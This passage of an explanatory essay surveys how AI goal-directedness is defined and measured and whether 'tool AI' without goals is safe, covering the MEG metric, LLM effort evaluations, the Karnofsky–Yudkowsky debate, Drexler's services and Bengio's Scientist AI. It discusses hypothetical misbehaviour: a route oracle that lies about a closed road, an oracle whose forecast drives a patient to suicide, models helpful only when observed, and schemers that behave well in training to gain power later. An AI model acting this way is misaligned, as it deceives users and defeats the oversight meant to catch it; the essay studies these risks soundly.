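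The same approach works when nobody knows a system's design. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without studying its brain or its training. Dennett imagined a visitor landing on a planet full of unfamiliar moving things. If natural selection had shaped them, the visitor could work out what they needed and what they could detect, and predict from that what they would do.

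Prediction from this stance assumes that the system is rational, but the queen remark is useful because the program plays badly. Dennett allowed for this. When a prediction fails, we usually revise the goals or information we ascribed to the system before we give up on its rationality. If we credit the chess program with a mistaken opinion about queens, its bad moves look sensible and an opponent can predict the next one.

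One worry is that this makes it too easy to have a goal. A thermometer behaves as if it wanted to display the temperature and believed that the room was at 20 degrees. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini separate *pure* interpretationism, which requires only that someone can interpret a system as having a belief, from *supplemented* interpretationism, which adds further conditions. Dennett adds the condition that ascribing beliefs and desires must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. A thermometer fails this condition because the expansion of the liquid in the tube already explains everything it does.

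Robot B is a harder case. A warehouse worker who has never seen its table can predict it very well by assuming that it wants to get to (8, 3). An engineer who has the table doesn't need that assumption, and will predict better when a crate is in the way. The worker expects the robot to go around, while the engineer looks up (4, 3), finds "east", and correctly predicts that it will push. So whether the intentional stance is the best one for Robot B seems to depend on what the observer knows and where the crates are. Dennett accepted at least the dependence on the observer, writing that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it.

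### Putting a number on it

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a formula. They express a hypothesis about what a system is trying to achieve as a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome. They then measure how much better than chance that hypothesis predicts the system's choices, and call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

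A goal on its own doesn't predict anything definite, because a system may pursue it well or badly. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that achieves it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) This keeps the prediction from assuming anything beyond the goal and the level of competence. For a single decision, the resulting policies have the form

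p<sub>β</sub>(a | s) = exp(β U(s, a)) / Σ exp(β U(s, a′))

where s is the situation, U(s, a) is the expected utility of option a, and the sum runs over all the options a′. The number β measures how reliably the system picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it picks the best option almost every time. Over a series of decisions, U(s, a) also has to take account of what the system will do later. The score is then

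MEG = max<sub>β</sub> E[ Σ ( log p<sub>β</sub>(a | s) − log 1/k ) ]

where k is the number of options at each decision, the sum runs over the decisions, and the average E is over what the system actually does. In words, find the β that makes the hypothesis fit best, and count how far it beats a uniform guess. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that smells cheese on its left or its right and goes one way or the other. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best-fitting prediction gives each of its choices a probability of 1. The log of 1 is 0, the log of ½ is −0.69, and the mouse scores 0.69 nats per choice. If it goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction is right on average to the extent of

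0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

and the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. If it chooses at random, the hypothesis is no better than guessing and the score is 0.

The score drops steeply, from 0.69 to 0.19, even though the mouse still gets the cheese four times out of five. The formula measures how predictable the goal makes the mouse, and occasional wrong turns greatly lower the score of a confident prediction. A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure is not accidental either, but they note that anyone who dislikes the result can make the scores of worse-than-random policies negative.

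Their small experiments used a grid of four rows by ten columns, with a goal square in one corner, a cliff along the top edge, and a wind that blew the agent towards the cliff 30 per cent of the time. As they mixed more random moves into the policy, its score fell towards zero. When they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four, the score for the official goal also fell, because many more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence of aiming at it. But the score stayed high when an algorithm searched for the best-fitting utility function. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the goal of reaching those particular squares predicted its behaviour better than the official goal did.

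They also prove a theorem that limits what behaviour can reveal about means and ends. If a system's choices affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. Suppose customers can receive their parcels only from the dock. Robot A then scores at least as high for getting parcels to the dock as for getting them to customers, however its engineers described its purpose. The theorem helps anyone worried about a system's long-term aims, because a system directed at an outcome next year must also show some direction in what it does tomorrow, but it also means that behaviour makes it harder to tell which of the two outcomes the system is ultimately after.

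### Doesn't some goal fit any behaviour?

One can give any system an objective the same way Hubinger and colleagues' bottle cap got one, by writing down a utility function that gives its highest score to exactly what the system does.

Robot B's trip from the south-west corner shows how serious the problem is. The robot makes nine moves and has five options each time, so a uniform guess gives its route a probability of one in 5⁹, or about one in two million. One hypothesis is that the robot is trying to be at (8, 3) after nine moves. It can get there by making seven moves east and two north in any order, so there are 36 possible routes, and the hypothesis gives each a probability of 1/36. Its score is log(5⁹/36), or about 10.9 nats. A silly rival hypothesis is that the robot wants to make exactly the nine moves it made, in that order. This gives the route a probability of 1, so it gets a higher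 score of log(5⁹), or about 14.5 nats.

MacDermott and colleagues reply to this objection that the user of the measure should choose which variables the utility function may refer to, and leave out the system's own actions. A utility function defined only over places can't reward moves directly. This rules out the crudest version of the trick, but not every version. A function that awards one point for the first cell on the robot's route, two for the second, and so on up to nine would single out the same route without referring to any move.

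A second reply is to penalize each hypothesis for its complexity. In earlier work on whether an observed system is better described as an agent or as a device, Laurent Orseau and colleagues did this by giving simpler utility functions a higher prior probability. For Robot B, specifying one of 100 cells takes log 100, or 4.6 nats, which leaves the dock hypothesis with 10.9 − 4.6 = 6.3. Specifying a list of nine moves with five options each takes 14.5 nats, exactly what the list gains by predicting so well. Its net score is therefore zero, as it should be, because the list only restates what the robot did.

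New observations further distinguish the hypotheses. If someone starts the robot in the north-west corner, it goes seven cells east and seven south. The list of nine moves predicts this trip wrongly, so a second list would be needed, whereas "go to (8, 3)" predicts it without any addition.

Behaviour always fits *some* utility function, but that doesn't make ascribing a goal empty, because a useful goal takes much less space to describe than the behaviour it predicts. However, the length of a description depends on the vocabulary. An observer whose language had a single word for Robot B's nine moves, but needed a paragraph for "(8, 3)", would at first favour the list of moves. After enough further trips from other corners, that observer would still come to favour the goal.

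### Stones, cheeses and probes

Rajcic and Søgaard raise several further problems for the formula, including one about a stone that craves cheese. Since the stone can't move, whatever it does is the best it can do, and its optimal behaviour looks just like random behaviour. They concede that the measure may already handle this case. It does, because assuming a goal can't help predict the behaviour of a system with only one option, so the stone scores zero. The bottle cap scores zero for the same reason. They reply in a footnote that zero is then also the highest score the stone could get, so every stone is as goal-directed as a stone can be. This is a problem only if zero means "has no goal". MacDermott and colleagues read the score as an amount of evidence, so zero means that watching the stone provides no evidence either way.

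They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. They think the verdict on this mouse depends on the model's setup. But if the utility function depends only on whether the mouse falls in, it can't favour either direction, and the mouse also scores zero.

Their question of whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese is much harder to dismiss. With one piece in the maze, both goals get the same score. A second piece would distinguish them, but it wouldn't distinguish "eat some cheese" from "eat something yellow". Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that gets cheese because it has learned to search for something yellow. Every experiment leaves some finer distinction untested. This problem also arises in practice, since in the grid with the enlarged goal, the best-fitting goal was narrower than the official one.

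Other agents make the calculation much harder. If two mice race for the same cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff, and an observer has to model what each mouse expects of the other to score that move. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations with many agents, without first assuming that any of them contains a goal.

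Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would reveal its goals. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance, and they conclude that goals are not directly encoded. The experiment is weak support for such a general claim. The networks sorted data points into classes and didn't pursue anything in an environment. The weights also plainly contained the information, since running a network on a few examples could show which task it performs. The experiment tested only one way of reading raw weights across many separately trained networks. Most probing research reads the activity of a single network while it runs, which is a different and easier problem.

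Behavioural measures describe a system only in the situations where someone has observed it, and no choice of formula removes this limitation. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move takes them into different parts of the environment. Arghal and colleagues add that a system with a bad internal objective may behave helpfully because helpfulness serves that objective for now. A system that is always helpful and one that is helpful only under observation have different dispositions, but an evaluator who has seen only the helpful behaviour will score them the same.

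### Unable or unwilling?

MEG is 0.19 for a mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time, whether it wants the cheese badly but has a poor sense of smell or smells perfectly well but doesn't care very much.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to tell such cases apart by measuring ability separately. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

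GD = (R − R₀) / (R\* − R₀)

Here R is the system's average performance, R₀ is what random choices would achieve, and R\* is the best that a system with the same abilities could do. A score of 1 means that the system performs as well as its abilities allow, even if the result is poor.

One study tested language models on simulated building blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10 per cent, so a careful builder measures several times and averages. With four blocks to choose from, picking two at random gives a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and always picking the two tallest gives 17. Suppose a model measures well enough to reach 16.8 but actually builds towers of 16. Its score is its actual gain over random choice divided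 by the gain it could have achieved, which is 1.0/1.8, or about 0.56.

To estimate R\*, Everitt and colleagues gave each model the measuring task alone, recorded its errors, and simulated the towers it would build with errors of that size. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably measure each several times, and went ahead without doing so. The length of the text the models had to track did not explain the drop.

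Models that used more of their ability on one task tended to do so on the others, and also tended to be more persistent in rebuilding a tower that kept falling down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it worse, but encouragement didn't get models to use their full ability. Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025, so the scores describe models several generations old. The method is the more lasting contribution because it shows that a model's performance can be a poor guide to its effort. On a task that required both planning and building, no model did perfectly, yet the top two scored close to 1, meaning they used nearly all of their ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost flawlessly when that was the whole task, but lost their advantage when they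 also had to plan.

"Unwilling" may be the wrong word for the low scorers. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained their models to give short answers and finish quickly. If so, a model that measures once is pursuing a different goal rather than neglecting all goals. Their test covers only the goal in the prompt. The method also assumes that a model understands how the small jobs fit into the big one, and that small jobs need less motivation than big ones. The models' written reasoning generally supports the first assumption, although on three of the four main tasks Everitt and colleagues had to prompt the models to look beyond their first idea.

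### What does a chatbot want?

Several philosophers have used Dennett's approach to judge whether people are right to ascribe wants to chatbots. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain interpretationism as the view that whether a system has beliefs and desires depends on how well they make sense of its behaviour, and that having them requires no particular kind of internal state. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) apply a version called objective interpretationism to chatbots. On their view, if the best interpretation of a chatbot's behaviour includes a desire to help the user, the chatbot has that desire in the same sense that anyone does, not just an "as if" desire.

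In practice, this means comparing interpretations of the system's behavior. A chatbot might be described as wanting to produce likely text or as wanting to give the user a helpful answer. The two descriptions predict the same reply to many questions, but they predict different replies when a user pastes in an essay full of spelling mistakes and asks for comments. A chatbot that wants to produce likely text might continue with more spelling mistakes, while one that wants to help would list corrections. If the chatbot reliably lists corrections, an interpreter has reason to prefer the second description. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring how well a language model "pursues" its own words would be uninformative, because any fixed policy gets the highest possible score for producing its own output. The hypothesized goal has to concern something beyond the text, such as whether the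 user's essay improves.

An interpreter also has to decide whose behaviour to interpret. The same model may be coaching one user through an exam while playing a pirate for another. Dung and Thormann (2026), citing Goldstein and Lederman, note that the mental states might belong to the model, to one running instance of it, or to a single conversation. This choice affects which goals the interpreter should attribute, since a desire for treasure may explain the behaviour in one conversation well but that of the model as a whole very poorly.

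Philosophers who find all this too generous can define a "quasi-desire" as whatever an interpretationist would call a desire, use it for prediction, and leave open whether it is a real desire. For someone who only wants to know what a chatbot will do, the two positions are equivalent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can't leave the question open, because they want to know whether AI systems have wellbeing. They conclude that language agents have beliefs and desires on every viable theory of this family.

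In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein treat a chatbot's internal representations and its dispositions to act as separate questions. The second is less simple than it looks. A person who wants something will usually choose it when asked and also work for it. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes an experiment that tests whether language models do both. The models chose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, and their preferences were coherent. The experimenters then tested whether the prospect of a preferred outcome made a model do better work.

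This required tasks on which a model can do better by trying harder. Standard tests of science, mathematics and programming were unsuitable because even a very forceful instruction to do well did not change the scores. The same instruction did improve persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese, as judged by a panel of language models. Offering the models what they had said they preferred did not improve their work on these tasks.

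On a dispositional account, the stated preferences aren't full desires if they lead only to more statements. But the result has another possible explanation. A desire leads to effort only when combined with a belief that the effort will help satisfy it, and the models may not have behaved as though the promised outcomes would arrive. Dennett thought that ascriptions of belief and desire always depend on each other in this way. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to deliver the outcomes where the model can observe them and see whether its essays improve.

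## Which account do tool-AI arguments presuppose?

People who propose tool AI usually say that such a system has no goals, and they want this claim to support a conclusion about safety. Whether it does depends on which of at least three things they mean by it.

### Three things "no goals" can mean

*The system has no goal slot.* Robot B, with its table of moves, is an example. If the claim is true, nobody can redirect the machine toward a new outcome by changing a single item, but the machine could already be heading toward any outcome. Programmers can check the claim for handwritten software by reading the code. For a trained network, researchers need experiments like the one Arghal and colleagues attempted, and if those find nothing, the slot may still exist in a form nobody looked for.

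*The system has a goal slot but no standing goal in it.* A user fills the slot with each request and the system clears it afterwards, as a navigation unit does with addresses. Clearing the slot guarantees that no earlier request remains in it. During a request, however, the goal guides the computation just as it does in Robot A. One way to check for a standing goal elsewhere in the system is to list everything that persists between requests, including the network's weights. Another is to make many unrelated requests and see whether some outcome keeps recurring. If a navigation app sends drivers past the same petrol station on the way to the airport, the beach and the hospital, although equally short routes avoid it, the app is pursuing a goal that no driver entered.

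*The system has no goal-like dispositions.* This claim is about behaviour, whatever is inside the system, and would guarantee the most. Taken literally, it rules out nearly every useful machine, since even a pocket calculator reliably displays the right sum. A sensible version has to exempt producing the answer and cover only the answer's effects. To check it, an evaluator has to observe the system in many situations, and can never observe them all.

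### Google Maps

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential case for tool AI in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation that studied the risks of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post, reproduces the argument. His example is Google Maps, which scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes that route can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky writes that the program "has no single parameter it is trying to maximize" and therefore has no reason to trick anybody.

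Karnofsky grants that one could "fit a utility function to its actions, as to any set of ...", but says such a function wouldn't be driving the program. He sets the dispositional account aside and makes a claim about what is inside the software, namely that it has "no driving utility function of any kind". He is right that a fitted function shows very little by itself, but he doesn't ask whether a goal might ever be the shortest description of what a tool does, as it was for Robot B.

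He also describes tools and agents as two-step programs. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool displays A and explains what it would lead to. Karnofsky thinks that in nearly all modern software, programmers can separate the calculation from the execution and leave the execution out. Describing the resulting program as wanting something would be "a category error".

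Robot A would become a tool in this sense if someone unplugged its wheels and gave it a screen. It would still store (8, 3) and search for the shortest route there. The parameter P is therefore a goal slot, and Karnofsky can't consistently mean that tools have none. P counts as a goal even though the unplugged robot never goes anywhere, because changing P directs the same search toward a new outcome, and if a worker carries the parcel along the displayed route, it arrives wherever P specified. When Karnofsky says that a tool lacks an overarching "want", he is denying that it has a standing goal.

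Karnofsky says he is not highly confident that intelligence always involves separable steps, and he accepts that a "black box" copy of a human mind might have no tool mode. A trained neural network is closer to such a copy than to Google Maps, because nobody wrote its steps and so nobody can simply delete one. Its engineers can still restrict its output to a screen, but the network determines what appears there.

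### The program in the emails

Karnofsky had already written his idea as code in an email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype. The exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011) contains two versions. The first, a two-line program from 13 May, takes some data and a hypothetical action, predicts the result, and prints the prediction. It has a world model but no goal slot, so it could predict what would happen if a driver turned east but couldn't recommend turning east.

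Two days later Karnofsky compared the system he had in mind to Google Maps, and the first step in his description was "You tell it your goal". On 18 May he sent a longer program to match. In tidied form, it looks like this:

```
answer(request):
    utility = build_utility_function(request)
    best_score = 0
    for each action in possible_actions:
        outcome = predict(action, data)
        score   = utility(outcome)
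        if score > best_score:
            best_score  = score
            best_action = action
    report(best_action)
```

Suppose a user in the south-west corner of the storeroom asks for the shortest way to the dock. The first line turns this request into a scoring rule, a step Karnofsky describes as "a human-quality function for understanding what the speaker wants". The rule might score any route that ends at (8, 3) as 100 minus its number of moves, and any other route as 0. The program then goes through a fixed list of actions, here all the possible routes, predicting the outcome of each from a fixed set of data and scoring it. The nine-move routes score highest, at 91, and the program reports the first of them it found. In Karnofsky's version, the report also breaks the plan into parts and shows what to expect at each stage. He thought only the prediction function would have to go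 beyond what people and computers could already do.

If the next user asks for (2, 9), the first line produces a new scoring rule and every other line stays the same. The program therefore passes the swap test, and `utility` is a goal slot. The slot is empty until a request arrives. The code and the 2012 description, with its parameter P, both best fit the claim that a tool has a slot but no standing goal. Only the two-line program lacks a slot, and it is much less useful.

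Karnofsky's original has no line that resets the best score, and it doesn't need one if the program restarts for each request. But an operator might leave it running. The robot is now at the dock, and (2, 9) is 12 moves away, so the best new route scores 88. That doesn't beat the 91 left over from the previous request, so the program reports the old route again. The bug is harmless, but it shows that whether a program has a standing goal depends on how people run it as well as how they write it.

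Karnofsky asked Tallinn which of the functions worried him. Tallinn named the prediction function, which he later called "a rug" that every potential problem gets swept under. He had already raised the possibility of "implicit goals", such as an oracle (an AI that only answers questions) that maximises the probability that its answer is true. He also asked what would happen if somebody gave it a really hard question, such as whether P = NP, and what would guarantee that working on the answer had no harmful side effects. Karnofsky replied that prediction is a calculation, and that people routinely think through an action without performing it.

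Each of them has a point about a different part of the program. Karnofsky's loop contains no step for acquiring more computers, as anyone can verify by reading it. But nobody had written `predict`. It takes one line of code for a floor of 100 cells, but engineers would probably have to train it for the whole world, and reading the loop around a trained network reveals very little about what the network does.

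Karnofsky called such a system enormously dangerous because "it would help its user get whatever that user wanted". He claimed that the danger would come from the user's goals.

### What would the planner select for?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied in 2012 that "it only shows you plans" sounds safe because it is stated in English. A programmer has to replace that sentence with mathematics that selects some outputs over others, and that mathematics determines what the system does. He listed four parts of Karnofsky's program that nobody knew how to build: understanding what the user wants, predicting the world, finding a good plan without trying every possible one, and explaining the plan.

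The third part matters because real planners can't go through all possible actions. Route-finding programs often use shortcuts that give up the guarantee of finding the best route. Anyone can count the moves in a solution to a Rubik's Cube, but it is very hard to tell whether a shorter one exists. The plan a system proposes therefore depends both on its goal and on which plans its search finds easily. Two planners with the same goal in their slots could recommend plans with very different side effects.

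The fourth part may be worse. A plan to cure a disease could rest on billions of calculations that no doctor can check. A programmer might respond by requiring that users correctly understand what a plan will lead to, but the program then has to model its users and choose what to show them by its effect on their beliefs. Suppose engineers score a navigation app on how accurately drivers know their arrival time. The motorway takes 10 to 30 minutes, and a back road always takes 40. The app sends everyone down the back road, because drivers there know exactly when they will arrive. Yudkowsky borrowed a darker example from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the oracle answers that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost and makes the forecast true.

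A comment below Karnofsky's argument points out that a tool could predict either what will happen if the user *carries out* an action or what will happen if the program *displays* it. Whether the tool will deceive its users can depend on which of these it predicts. Suppose there are two routes to a destination, and a user who ignores the app never gets there. The two predictions can then differ, because the user may not follow the route the app displays.

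| Message on the screen | User follows it | Arrives if they follow it | Arrives after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take route X | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Take route Y | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Take route X (with a false warning that Y is closed) | 100% | 90% | 90% |

A program that scores messages by the third column recommends route X, and lying would not improve its score, whereas a program that scores them by the last column picks the lie. Both receive the same request and clear their slots afterwards, so neither has a standing goal. Karnofsky evidently had the first program in mind, since he described the display as showing what would follow from "your following those instructions". He said there is no reason to expect trickery, but that depends on engineers building the first program, and lacking a standing goal doesn't ensure that they will.

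Yudkowsky thought that making a planning oracle safe would require much the same expertise as making an agent safe, because the two would look more alike on the inside than on the outside. He didn't conclude that a planning oracle was a bad idea. On the representational account, he is clearly right about the internal similarity of Karnofsky's two instruction sets, which differ only in the last step.

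### Services that wait for requests

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that studies of very advanced AI usually treat it as "a mind in a rational utility-directed agent". He preferred to start from what AI systems do, which is to "provide services by performing tasks" (abstract). *Book Review*, a discussion of the report on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives the example of a superintelligent Google Translate, which would handle hundreds of languages and complicated multilingual puns but would still be just a translation app.

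Drexler's proposal allows for agents. *Comprehensive AI Services*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him as saying that "agents are a class of service-providing products". A company could sell an agent that books holidays, and that agent would need to store the destination. Drexler denies that advanced AI has to be a single agent that pursues one goal in everything it does.

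Drexler is more explicit in a recent essay. Its title, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), suggests the strongest of the three claims, but he grants that "Systems can represent goals, reason about goals, and behave in goal-directed ways". He again claims that AI systems have no standing goal by default. He argues that they lack a goal such as survival as "a foundational organizing principle", and instead apply their intelligence "when prompted or given a role", which he calls "responsive agency".

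Drexler bases his argument on the difference between what evolution and training select for. Evolution kept organisms that survived and reproduced, so survival shaped everything about them. Training adjusts a network's parameters to improve its performance on tasks, and the network's own persistence is not part of the objective. Training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all. Drexler compares training to breeding dogs and cattle, which people selected for usefulness, not for survival in the wild. He suggests organising large projects around such systems the way human institutions already work. Some systems would draft alternative plans, people would choose among them, other systems would carry out tasks with limited authority and resources, and others would monitor the results.

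The essay also lists exceptions, which Drexler calls "contingent agency". Language models learn from text written by people who want to stay alive and gain power, and can reproduce those patterns in contexts that elicit them. Reinforcement learning, persistent architectures and economic pressure can also produce goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour. Drexler regards these risks as easier to correct than a built-in drive, since they arise from particular design choices. But learning from human text and reinforcement learning are both standard in building today's language models, so his default describes current systems less well than the title implies.

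He also does not treat the lack of a standing goal as a guarantee of safety. He expects selection for pleasing people to cause serious harm, and cites social media algorithms that produced addiction and polarisation after engineers optimised them for engagement. Those algorithms did what their makers selected them to do, without pursuing goals of their own.

### Scientist AI

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI, and they have since tried to show mathematically why it should be safe. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say they are concerned about implicit agency, or "goal-directed behavior that designers never specified". This wording is about dispositions, so it would cover an unwanted goal whether it was stored in one place or spread across the network's weights.

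The core of the design is a predictor that resembles Karnofsky's two-line program. Given some context, it returns the probability that a statement is true, and it recommends nothing. Training pushes these probabilities towards the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from a fixed starting point and a fixed body of evidence. A sentence such as "I must not let them shut me down" enters the training data as a record that a certain person wrote it on a certain date. The predictor must then explain why someone would write it, whereas an ordinary language model learns to continue the text. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects. The predictor is also stateless, meaning it keeps no record of earlier queries.

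Any goals the whole system needs go into a scaffold, the ordinary code around the predictor, where they are "explicit rather than hidden in learned weights". *AI Safety* (2026) describes this as "separating prediction from outcome-seeking agency" and gives the example of a scaffold proposing to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the consequences, and another layer of code compares the estimates with safety thresholds before allowing the installation. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the combined system may well be an agent. They want its goals to be written where an auditor can read them, and the predictor to have no goal-like dispositions of its own.

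A predictor can be perfectly accurate and still steer what it predicts. In an example that Bengio and colleagues analyse, a number goes up or down by one at each step. Before each step, the predictor announces the probability that the number will go up, and any probability it announces between 25 and 75 per cent becomes the actual probability. (Market forecasts can affect markets in a similar way.) One predictor always announces 50 per cent, and the number wanders. Another announces 75 per cent whenever the number is below 5, 25 per cent whenever it is above 5, and 50 per cent at 5. Both predictors are perfectly accurate, but the second moves the number towards 5. Starting from 0, the number takes ten steps on average to reach 5, and in the long run it spends about 78 per cent of its time within one step of 5.

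The second predictor could be a table with no memory and nowhere to store a goal. Yet it returns the number to 5 from any starting point, so it has a dispositional goal.

Bengio and colleagues want to exclude such predictors with a condition they call *consequence-invariance*. Roughly, if two futures are interchangeable as far as the starting assumptions go, swapping them must not change how the predictor treats them. In the example, up and down are interchangeable. Let b(z) be the announced probability of going up from z, minus one half. The condition then requires

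b(−z) = −b(z)

which means that b(0) must be zero. A predictor that steers towards 5 has to lean upwards at 0, so it fails the test. One that steers towards 0 passes, however, because leaning up below 0 and down above it is perfectly symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues point this out themselves. They add that the condition is hard to certify by observing a system from outside, and they impose it on the training process because a partly trained predictor would almost certainly violate it.

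They also prove a bound on how often training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Untrained predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, and R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Nobody can currently calculate either number for a real system, so the theorem mainly shows what engineers would have to establish.

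Under the theorem, a predictor is dangerous if using it, even behind its safety filter, raises the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, whether the bad answers come from a hidden optimizer or from ordinary errors. Of the proposals here, this one is the closest to an argument for the claim that would matter for safety, but it also leaves the most unproven.

### From "no slot" to "safe", and back

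A system without a goal slot can still be unsafe. The predictor that steers towards 5 has no slot, but it could kill someone if the number were the dose of a drug. Having a slot also doesn't necessarily make a system harmful, since a route planner has one and harms nobody. These examples don't settle whether large networks can do serious damage without a slot.

The planner's harmlessness also has little to do with how it stores its destination. It models little besides roads, and its users mostly want to get to work. If the same loop had an excellent model of politics and a user who wanted to run the country, its plans could be very dangerous, even though it would still store the goal in the same kind of slot and the program would still clear it after each request.

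Storing goals in an explicit slot can even make a system safer, because engineers can read and correct them. This is why Bengio and colleagues want the goals in the scaffold.

People who warn about advanced AI often rely on the dispositional account. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post about a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, summarises the first step of their argument as the claim that one can view advanced AI "as though it has its own desires". According to the post, they accept that AI doesn't really have wants. Replying that computers don't want anything therefore denies something they haven't asserted. A better reply would be that advanced AI won't *behave* as though it had desires, and that requires evidence about behaviour.

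### What links one query to the next?

The best argument for tool AI is that without a standing goal, nothing connects one request to another. Seizing power, for example, would take many steps over months. If a tool slants its answer today to set up a better opportunity tomorrow, it will have a different goal in its slot by then, and the opportunity will be of no use to it. A tool might still give a bad or manipulative answer to a single question, but someone can catch and correct that answer before much else depends on it.

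Bengio and colleagues give a sense of how strong this argument could be. They imagine using their predictor to screen the replies of a mental-health chatbot, where severe harm to 100 users would require it to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of them. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 would be

(1/100)<sup>10,000</sup> = 10<sup>−20,000</sup>

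They offer this only as an illustration. Their theorem doesn't assume independence, but the illustration does, which is why the number is so small. A predictor with one general flaw, such as rating flattering replies as harmless, could make all 10,000 errors without any memory or plan. If one predictor in 100 had that flaw, the share would be one in 100.

The argument therefore assumes that a system's answers to different queries won't all push the world in the same direction unless a stored goal connects them. This is an assumption about dispositions, and it could fail in several ways. The same weights produce every answer, so any bias in them affects every answer. The world can also carry the effects of one answer forward to the next. The predictor that steers towards 5 has no memory, but each forecast moves the number, and the next forecast starts from the new value.

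Another program can also supply the connection. Tallinn imagined a simple "master" program that keeps asking an oracle which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Even if the oracle discarded the goal after every answer, the master program would supply it again. Software can do the same for a language model by resending a prompt at every step. Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop would "probably though not definitely" be trivial. But part of his case was a prediction that people would not connect a powerful system to the world until they were very confident that it was safe.

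In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares argues that anything that "skillfully generates and enacts long-term plans" despite many obstacles almost certainly contains some strong optimization that steers the world into particular states. A tool generates plans but doesn't enact them. If a person asks it for a new plan at every obstacle, the person and the tool together fit Soares's description, but the aim can belong entirely to the person. If it does, the tool would help someone with the opposite aim just as well. An evaluator can test this by requesting plans for a thousand unrelated or opposed purposes and checking whether the plans share an outcome that the requests don't explain, as with the petrol station.

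## Does training tend to produce a separate goal slot?

Karnofsky's program has a goal slot because he wrote one into it. Training selects a network's weights only for the behaviour they produce, and good behaviour could come from either a planner with a stored goal or a large collection of habits. People have argued from first principles about whether training is more likely to produce the planner or the habits.

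### Clean and messy goal-directedness

In *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness* (2023), Joe Carlsmith calls a system's goal-directedness *clean* if its cognition divides into a goal slot and a "goal-pursuing engine", which consists of its world model, its ability to reason about means, and its other skills. Goal-directedness is *messy* if it comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that particular situations set off, with no clear line between what the system wants, what it believes and what it can do.

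Carlsmith says he isn't fully clear on the distinction, but he treats it as a matter of degree, with people somewhere in the middle. A person can reason out how to do an unfamiliar task, but may also grab a cookie without having decided to. He expects AI systems to be mixed as well. The need to cope with many environments favours explicit reasoning, while the need to act fast in a few familiar ones favours rules of thumb. A bond trader with good instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, though the same instincts might fail with cryptocurrency.

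Carlsmith asked whether training might produce a *schemer*, a model that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. Discussions of scheming often assume that training could make a small change to the contents of the goal slot, and that all the model's capabilities would then serve the new goal. If the model is messy, with no separate goal slot, training would have to alter its tastes and patterns of attention throughout.

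A messy schemer might also do its job worse. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for work on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or money, but loves the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion makes him slow and distracted however hard he tries.

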